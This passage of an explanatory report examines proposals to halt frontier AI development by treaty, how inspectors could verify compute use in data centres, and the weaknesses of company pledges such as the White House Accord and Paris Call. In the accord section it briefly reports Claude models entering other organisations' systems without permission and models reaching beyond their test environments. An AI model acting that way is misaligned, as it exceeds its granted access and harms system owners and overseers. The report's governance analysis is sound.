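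A state withdrawing from the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still attack it if it resumed banned work. These terms are much harsher than those of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and could deter a government from signing.

### Enforcing a halt on a large, unwilling government

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development. The Internet Governance Project (IGP), a research group co-founded by Georgia Tech professor Milton Mueller, replied that a pause could not work. IGP argued that even if inspectors reliably caught violations, other countries could not force "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power" to comply.

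If American intelligence agencies found evidence of a banned training run in China, China could veto both the inspection and the finding of a violation, because the draft does not stop an accused council member from voting. The United States could impose sanctions, but the remaining options would be cyberattacks or military strikes on a nuclear power, and China would have good reason to doubt that the United States would carry them out.

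Mueller's objection is weaker when applied to a smaller country. If the United States and China both wanted to stop such a country, they could cut off its chips and much of its trade. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite heavy sanctions, but nuclear weapons, unlike frontier AI, do not require a constant supply of the world's most complex electronics.

MIRI expects the large powers to comply mainly out of self-interest. Scher (2025) argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over rivals, whereas a superintelligence nobody could control would kill its makers too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) contends that a moratorium becomes possible when the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefits of geopolitical supremacy.

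A simple calculation shows what this requires. Suppose a government would gain *B* by building a superintelligence it could control and lose *L* if control failed, which has probability *p*. It does better to hold back when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*

If the loss is nine times as large as the gain, the government should hold back once *p* exceeds 10 percent. But holding back removes the danger only if its rival does the same. If China expects the United States to build superintelligence anyway, China would face much of the risk whatever it did. Each government would therefore have to believe that the danger is high and that it could detect cheating by the other.

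IGP doubts that governments would commit to such a system. It had earlier tried to promote a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that the hard part was getting rival states to join, rather than knowing what to do.

Still, IGP overstates the objection. Nobody could force the United States or the Soviet Union to obey their nuclear arms treaties either, yet they dismantled thousands of weapons under them because each saw a benefit. Those treaties lasted only as long as both sides wanted them. The United States, for example, withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences.

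Hardware could provide some enforcement without war. Scher and colleagues mention giving the United States and China switches to permanently disable each other's clusters, or keeping important data centres in third countries, but they leave both ideas out of the draft. The draft does allow for remote switches under the council's control, but the accused country could veto their use. Finke assumes that no such switches exist and that the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

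### How the authors think the agreement could fail

In his 2025 talk, Scher said he was unsure whether inspectors could find small data centres or confirm that research had stopped. He also said that the United States and China might each hide some chips and put leading scientists to work on a secret project, and that a government that expected the agreement a year in advance would have time to build a hidden facility.

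Scher's greatest concern about timing was that AI might start to do AI research itself. Inspectors can interview a few thousand scientists, but if AI did the research, they would have to find every computer running a capable model. By June 2026, he thought AI would be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, when any agreement took effect.

This would undermine one of the draft's main compromises, which lets people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues allowed this because, in August 2025, they did not think those models could do much to speed up the development of superintelligence. If a dangerous model existed, inspectors would have to control its use as well as its training. Barnett, a co-author of the draft, notes that training might take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running the model might take only a few. The largest open models take up only about a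 terabyte, so a government could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

Barnett also ranks the possible failures by how easily governments could reverse them. Governments could repair tampered monitoring equipment or persuade a reluctant state to accept inspection, but they could hardly undo advances in algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now, even if they are not yet ready to stop training.

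### The route to the full agreement

Scher and colleagues describe six stages that could lead to the agreement and continue after it. In the first, the American and Chinese leaders would issue a joint declaration that included a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential services. In the second, the two countries would set up secure communication channels, exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems each year, and give notice of large training runs. In the third, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance.

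The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth stage. Governments would use the fifth to work on safety and on problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power, before allowing superintelligence in the sixth.

Scher and colleagues describe six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, and give no dates for them. A gradual approach would let two governments that distrust each other test each other's good faith before either gave up much. But training could continue for the first three stages, while algorithms improved and chips spread. The earlier text from *If Anyone Builds It* advised against small steps that only kept the option of a halt open.

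### When the limits should end

The draft has no end date. The institute suggests lifting the limits after years of success in alignment research, once experts agree that the methods work. This research aims to make AI systems reliably do what people want. The institute also mentions strong controls on misuse and an internationally monitored project to develop AI. None of these conditions appears in the draft's articles. Since the council acts only by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely.

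In 2026, Finke looked for a better model in earlier weapons and environmental agreements. None set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. They mostly covered how a country could leave or when the parties would decide whether to renew.

A fixed end date for the limits is clear and has plenty of precedent, but the danger may not have passed by then, and companies could spend the final year preparing to race. Progress in safety tracks the danger better but is harder to measure. Finke gives the example of a system that testers attacked for 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated it in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If the first test had been the condition for lifting the limits, governments would have lifted them too soon.

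Finke recommends that the limits last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. The parties would have to approve the conditions, which should prevent rules that were far too strict or too lax. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement.

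Under Finke's plan, the limits expire unless the parties act, so an impatient government could end them by refusing to cooperate, while under MIRI's draft a cautious government could refuse to cooperate to keep them going. Finke's version would probably be easier to sign, but it offers less protection if alignment research takes longer than five years.

Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could do the alignment research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems capable of this work might be untrustworthy and hard to control, and that more capable ones would be riskier to build.

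When a pause starts may matter as much as how long it lasts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which each month of delay gives researchers time to learn but also exposes people to existing models. In its main scenario, a one-month pause at the start multiplies the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 1.12, or about 1.29 if developers use the pause to move their research chips to safety work. Later pauses help less, and a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good because the existing model is already so dangerous. The result could reverse if stronger models made later safety research much more productive.

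### Lost benefits, concentrated power and restricted research

A long halt would delay the medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth that more capable AI might bring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this, and accept that the agreement would hurt the AI industry and give up America's lead. They point out that people could keep today's models and continue to build specialised ones. But today's models would slowly go out of date, because developers could add only a little training. Their main argument is that no benefit justifies a 10 percent risk of extinction. A reader who thinks the risk is nearer 0.1 percent could reasonably reach a different conclusion.

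The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, because it concentrates computing power in fewer places and tracks researchers. IGP objects that any effective pause would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Scher and colleagues respond that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology ever made. They suggest narrow legal powers and public reporting as safeguards. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it does not address the power the draft gives two governments over all the others.

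Restrictions on research also raise a legal problem, particularly in the United States, where the constitution protects free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated some nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. Scher points out that governments already restrict research on biological and chemical weapons, and argues that a ban on some AI research would be less strange than it sounds.

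Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", and their November draft is milder than the earlier text. The earlier text covered all research into forms of AI beyond machine learning and proposed monitoring the whereabouts of some researchers. The November draft covers only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it mentions monitoring only researchers' employment. Officials would have to decide what counts as a material advance, and a scientist who misjudged this could face prison.

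## How inspectors could check what a data centre is doing

MIRI's draft, like most proposed AI treaties, assumes that inspectors could catch a banned training run. They would have to find every large group of chips and work out what the chips were computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out how governments might do both. Baker and Kulp work at RAND, an American research institute. Their team reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 specialists in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations, asking them to point out errors and omissions or answer technical questions.

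*Verifying International Agreements on AI* concludes that governments could eventually build six largely separate layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The people-based layers need little preparation, but a determined government could probably defeat the hardware layers until researchers solve several open problems.

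At a declared site, inspectors need to know that the company did the work it reported, that this work obeyed the rules, and that the chips did nothing else. They also have the separate task of checking that nobody is hiding a large cluster elsewhere. A system that does any one of these four things badly will probably fail, because a government that wants to cheat will choose the weakest point.

### From the declaration to the first visit

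A company might own a data centre with 20,000 H100 chips in a country that has joined a treaty with MIRI's proposed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. It might say the chips are used only for inference, which means running existing models for customers. If all the chips worked on one training run instead, they would reach the cap in about 35 hours.

The company first registers its chips and declares what each group of them did and when. It also stores the records needed to repeat the work, including the model, the code and a log of customers' requests. These records are among its most valuable secrets, so inspectors would not normally read them directly.

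Inspectors then visit the site to count the chips, compare a random sample of serial numbers with the chip registry, and install tamper-evident cameras. They may also watch the exits to stop anyone removing chips between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that governments could set up a registry and begin such inspections within a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

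Once they know how many chips there are, inspectors can draw up an account much like the one for plutonium:

unexplained chip-hours = (number of chips × hours) − chip-hours of verified work

In 30 days, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 700,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent of the total, so to show that it stayed under a cap of that size, the company has to prove what its chips were doing for at least 95 percent of the chip-hours. With a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, it would only have to account for a little over half.

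Baker and colleagues designed their methods for larger violations, which would occupy thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand chips working for two months would do about four times the computing that MIRI's cap allows.

### What the hardware could show

The chips could provide the most direct evidence. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could keep a signed record of the code and data behind each result, and count the records so that nobody could delete one unnoticed. Inspectors could then detect a false declaration, a forbidden model or an undeclared job.

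Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced some of the necessary features, but Baker and colleagues doubt these would withstand attack by a capable government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Flaws in a chip's design usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips designed in each other's countries.

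Separate devices avoid some of these problems because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. One such device, a network tap, records data passing between servers. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, whereas inference can run on separate groups of chips with little traffic between them. A tap at the imaginary data centre might therefore expose a training run that the company had declared as serving customers. But a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it would have to keep only samples. Nobody has fully worked out how to use those samples to confirm that the chips are running the declared job. Tapping every chip, rather than every server, would require new hardware.

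The third layer measures physical signs such as electricity use and temperature. If the chips drew far more power than the declared work required, inspectors would suspect a second job. But power is only a rough guide, because a chip may use less than 1 percent of its capacity or as much as 90 percent, depending on the work. Chips also repeat some calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a run is declared at 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. An innocent discrepancy of that size would be much larger than the 5 percent that matters at the imaginary data centre.

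Inspectors would therefore combine the sensors with tests of the declared work. They would pick records at random, repeat those jobs on computers that both sides trust, and see whether the results matched. If a fraction *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*

If 5 percent of the records are false, 100 checks have a more than 99 percent chance of finding at least one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that 3,200 checks would be 96 percent likely to catch a company that falsified only one record in a thousand, however many records it kept. Inspectors would still need the chip-hour account to notice missing records.

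Repeating a job is a less reliable test when tiny rounding differences change the result, because the answers may not match even if the job was reported honestly. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published software that removes these differences from one of its leading models, reportedly with little loss of speed. This should make it easier to check inference. Researchers have run only limited experiments on checking training this way.

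Inspectors could also make a large training run impractical instead of trying to recognise one. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still answer customers' questions in text but could not efficiently train a model together. At the imaginary data centre, one group working alone would need about 226 days to reach the cap, 156 times as long as all the chips working together would need.

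That would meet Scher and Thiergart's standard for verification and enforcement, which is to raise the cost of cheating by "multiple orders of magnitude", for example by making a banned run take more than 100 times as long. They think engineers could set up the limits within a year using mostly existing equipment. But the limits would interfere with some permitted work, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow connections would make them less effective.

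### Evidence from people

Large AI projects also involve many people who could report violations. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centres. A whistleblower programme would show some employees parts of their company's declaration in confidence and ask whether they were true. Regular meetings with inspectors would make it harder for a government to silence these employees, and the programme could offer anonymity and rewards. An engineer who knew about a hidden training run could expose it even if every sensor reading looked normal.

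Interviews can reveal a violation that nobody meant to disclose, because people who have agreed on a false story may contradict one another. Inspectors would ask only about agreed subjects, to protect trade secrets. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can look for violations without a country's cooperation, using informants, intercepted communications and hacking. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. Smaller countries could rely partly on the great powers, since the United States and China have their own reasons to watch each other. But other countries may find it hard to judge evidence from a secret source.

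All three layers work less well if only a few loyal people know about the violation, which becomes easier to arrange as AI does more of the engineering.

### From an unexplained gap to a finding

If inspectors can verify only 92 percent of the month's chip-hours, the other 8 percent would be enough for a banned run, but the gap does not prove one took place. Some chips may have been idle or broken. At the failure rate Meta reported when it trained Llama 3, a site with 20,000 chips would have about ten unexpected hardware failures a day.

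The inspectors would first ask the company for an explanation. They could compare its maintenance records with the camera footage and power readings, and re-run more of the work from the hours in question. If this did not settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating gradually to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary shutdown of the cluster or partial penalties.

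They also suggest a way to work out who was responsible for a violation, since a customer renting the chips might have broken the rules without the owner's knowledge. Cloud providers and governments would have to report violations they discovered. If one of them failed to report a violation it should have noticed, inspectors could treat this as a sign that it was involved.

The inspectors might conclude that the company had complied, that it had broken the cap, or that they could not tell. Because their methods are so imprecise, they could often be unable to tell. MIRI's draft would then require the owner to switch off the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. But a shutdown could do serious harm if hospitals or other essential services depended on the data centre.

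### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Governments are unlikely to accept inspections that let a rival copy a model or learn about military work. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove the result to another party without revealing the data. With these methods, an inspector might learn only that a training run had stayed under the cap.

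One method is Confidential Computing, a chip feature that releases encrypted data only to a program both sides have approved. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

Inspectors could also use a small computing centre that both sides guard. The inspectors would supply and protect the computers so they could trust the results. The inspected country would control the exits and communications so that only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", could leave. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a related design, with data links that work in only one direction, and says that engineers could build it now with proven technology.

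Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that would collect evidence for a jointly guarded centre to test. It would sit on the links between a data centre and the outside world and calculate hashes of the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal the data. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, but they could later select some and require the company to produce the matching data inside the jointly guarded centre. Optical splitters would let each side watch the device's output, so neither would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

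Each side might still fear that the other had hidden spying equipment in the monitoring devices. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published design and check a random sample of the devices by taking them apart.

Military computing is harder to inspect, because a government may refuse to let even a sealed test near classified code. Limits on the connections between chips would help, because inspectors can check these limits with cameras and site visits, without reading code. The government would still have to reveal where the chips were, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. A treaty could instead exempt some military chips, but only a few, because 500 H100s could reach MIRI's cap in about two months.

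### Finding an undeclared site

None of these checks work if the banned run takes place at a site the inspectors do not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls. Inspectors can recognise large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. In one test, an image classifier identified every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container.

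The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government concealed it.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. Tracking is easiest for new chips, since fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones and only three companies make the high-speed memory they use. Existing chips are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15 percent of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest but still have about a million unaccounted for.

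A chip could also help prove where it is. A server sends it a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away, and several servers can narrow down the area. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such a system would take two to four years to develop. The main uncertainty is whether chips can protect the secret keys they use to sign their replies.

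Export controls may bring location checks into use before any treaty does. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* describes these checks as a key proposal for enforcing American limits on chip sales. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require a way to track advanced chips through inspections, company statements or location signals. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this.

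*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates two remote checks as relatively established: video inspections, and live video tours in which an auditor directs the person holding the camera. Governments could use them now to enforce export controls and to learn which methods might work for a later AI agreement.

### What exists and what engineers still have to build

Most of the times in this table come from Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 survey. The estimate for the network device is from Cankaya and colleagues, and the assessment of the people-based methods is from Baker and colleagues.

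| Method | State of development | Estimated time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry and on-site counts | Possible now if governments allow access | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between chips | Possible with small changes to existing equipment | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of exits | Nuclear arms inspectors have used it | Under 2 years |
| Recognising work from power use and similar signs | Promising tests, but not against a government trying to cheat | Under 2 years |
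| Location signals | Technically simple, but chip security is uncertain | 2–4 years |
| Re-running declared work | Limited experiments and a pilot under construction | 1–5 years |
| Secure processor sealed in with each AI chip | Early research | 2–5 years |
| Device that hashes a data centre's outside traffic | Design and software simulation only | A few months for a demonstration |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Long used in other fields | Little preparation |

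In 2026, the hardware work is still at the design and pilot stage. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system for re-running declared work, and Lucid Computing is also working on verification, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that combines methods including random checks of stored records, repeated calculations on different kinds of computer, and physical isolation of the data centre.

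Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that does part of the job at full speed. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts that cost less than the team's time. They want security specialists to try to break it before anyone relies on it.

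A reply in the online discussion of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that inspectors check inference first and audit finished models until methods for checking training are ready. That order would work better for a treaty on how companies use AI than for one that caps training, because an audit of a finished model comes after the training run that the cap was meant to prevent.

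Few people work on these problems. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which he calls the first of its kind, with about 40 participants. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for research on secure processors attached to AI chips, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for related work. The IAEA's annual verification budget is many times larger. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* nevertheless concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

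An inspection agency would also have trouble hiring. According to AMC Insights (2026), inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW loses experienced staff because it limits their service to seven years, a rule that an AI agency could avoid. Inspectors would also need regular retraining, since AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

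### Smaller clusters and more efficient training

Better algorithms make inspection harder even at a declared site. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year and the parties lower the cap to match, then after two years a violation at the imaginary data centre would use about 0.5 percent of the month's chip-hours instead of 5 percent. The company would then have to account for 99.5 percent of its chip-hours. Power sensors are unlikely to be that accurate, so inspectors would depend more on secure chips, which are harder to develop.

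Developers can spread training over many small sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors might have to monitor data centres with only a few hundred chips. But a widely dispersed project might involve more people who could report it.

Power sensors would also miss a small group that used only a few chips to run an existing model or test a new algorithm. Secure chips or network taps might detect such work, but only on hardware that inspectors already monitor. Baker and colleagues leave most small-scale computing out of their plan, partly to avoid intrusive checks on ordinary computers.

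The newest models should be easier to monitor. The United Nations notes that the compute used to train frontier AI has doubled roughly every six months for a decade, so its developers still need large, visible data centres. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections could keep any particular capability out of reach forever. They would use verification mainly to understand the most advanced systems early and prepare defences before similar systems became cheap enough for many others to build. A halt lasting decades, as MIRI proposes, would require much more from inspectors.

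## Company pledges and the labs' own plans for an oversight body

No treaty requires inspections of this kind yet, so checks on frontier developers still depend heavily on the companies' own promises. The most prominent is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six American companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six weeks later, another group of companies and governments signed a declaration in Paris. Developers have also asked governments to create bodies to oversee them, but critics suspect the developers want rules that would keep out competitors.

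### The White House Accord

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the six signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026), so the title does not refer to superintelligence in the treaty drafters' sense.

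Before the accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed tests in which models reached beyond their test environments. Technology leaders had also suggested slowing frontier development to avoid losing control of it, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The accord does not include a slowdown. Basu (2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

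Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is supposed to set up four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
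4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The reports therefore go to the company's own directors. The four layers give no government agency a right to read them and carry no penalty for a company that skips one. The auditor assesses only whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company with weak controls could pass as long as they worked as designed.

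Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, CBS News reported in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). But courts cannot enforce a moral duty as they can a constitution. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

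A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, follows up on the accord. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is among its leaders (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". However, they discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The defence undersecretary Emil Michael, one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks and other incidents. Officials could eventually learn more from this system than from the accord.

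The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December each company is to form its monitoring team, hire an auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The news site Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said the deadlines added "heft" to the accord, which it still called nonbinding.

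### The trouble with choosing your own auditor

Each signatory picks and pays its own auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists tested how much this matters, using polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, factories hired their own auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other teams repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80 percent less likely to wrongly report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

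Governments could copy these changes at little cost. For example, the signatories could pay into a common fund and let the task force or a testing institute assign the auditors. Repeat measurements would be harder because experts do not yet agree on how to measure a model's safety, whereas the methods for measuring smoke are well established.

Evidence from the chemical industry is also discouraging. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme with no penalties for members that ignored it. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. They suspected that some poor performers had joined to benefit from the programme's reputation.

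AI companies have kept some of their earlier promises. Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford (2025) scored 16 companies on the voluntary commitments they made to the Biden White House, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was only about 50 percent. Companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders cannot credit them for it.

### The Paris Call

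President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine signatory countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The list changed as signatures came in. An earlier one, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries and ten companies, the same nine plus Sakana AI of Japan.

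According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call.

The developers' main new promise in Paris was to build "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". It covers models in training and models that a company uses only internally, which is valuable because a dangerous model could do harm before its release. But the declaration does not specify when the companies must use these mechanisms or who could order them to. The words "within their control" also exclude copies that other people have downloaded, and signatories such as Mistral and Black Forest Labs publish models for anyone to download.

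The other commitments leave developers similar leeway. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices", so a company could argue that it already does enough. They promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, which adds little in a country without such standards. The version in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to the Canadian text's list of urgent priorities, but does not specify a method or an inspector.

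CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration was too weak to be effective. It sets no shared limits on risk, which is a step back from the pledges companies made in Seoul in 2024. Sixteen companies, including Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised there to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, but the pledge did include a condition for stopping. In 2025, CeSIA had helped organise a campaign for governments to agree on shared limits, or "red lines", by the end of 2026.

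Still, the Paris Call contains two commitments that the White House Accord lacks. Its signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format in a shared public repository, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. If the signatories and governments carry this out, outsiders would have more information to judge whether a company has kept its word.

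### What the developers have asked for

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders described an international agency, similar to the IAEA, that would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether a company met safety standards, and restrict how the company deployed a model. Companies would start by voluntarily adopting some of the requirements the agency might one day impose, and individual countries would then write them into law. The leaders also suggested that the major governments or companies might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grew each year.

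OpenAI still treats an international body as an eventual goal. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026 that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails and that safety should not be left to technology companies (Newsday, 2026). A forum that writes guidelines would have far less power than the inspectorate OpenAI's leaders described in 2023.

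Anthropic argued the same month for the option of a slowdown that others could verify. That condition lets the company keep going until someone can check its rivals, and most of the hardware needed for such checks is still being designed or piloted. Anthropic's history explains the condition. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause alone, arguing that stopping would not make anyone safer if less careful competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has similarly allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

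These positions are reasonable for a single company in a race, but they also mean that each company's restraint depends on everyone else's.

In 2024, chief executives Altman and Amodei also called for versions of a coalition led by the United States. In Amodei's version, democracies would secure a lead by controlling the supply of chips, then offer other countries the benefits of AI in return for support. Such a coalition is hard to combine with a verifiable slowdown, because China would have to join the slowdown but would have good reason to speed up if it saw a coalition forming to stay ahead of it. Supporters reply that a secure lead would give the coalition time to spend on safety, but its members would have to choose to use the lead that way.

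More than 1,200 employees signed their own statement on AI safety in July 2026. It commits only the signatories, not their employers. But a frontier developer cannot easily replace its research staff, so these employees have more influence than their legal position suggests. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, over 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. In that case, employees used their influence to overrule the board that was meant to supervise the company. Nobody knows whether they would use it as readily to stop a training run.

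### A self-regulator for AI

Developers have also suggested a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA is a private organisation funded by the firms it regulates. It writes rules, examines firms' records, and can fine, suspend or expel firms that break the rules. A similar body for AI is appealing because it could hire specialists at industry salaries, which the IAEA and the OPCW cannot match, and could change technical rules faster than a legislature.

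FINRA's power comes from the law, however. A brokerage that deals with the public must belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only one. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. A firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop dealing with the public. An AI regulator would have no way to enforce its rules on a company that could resign its membership and keep training models.

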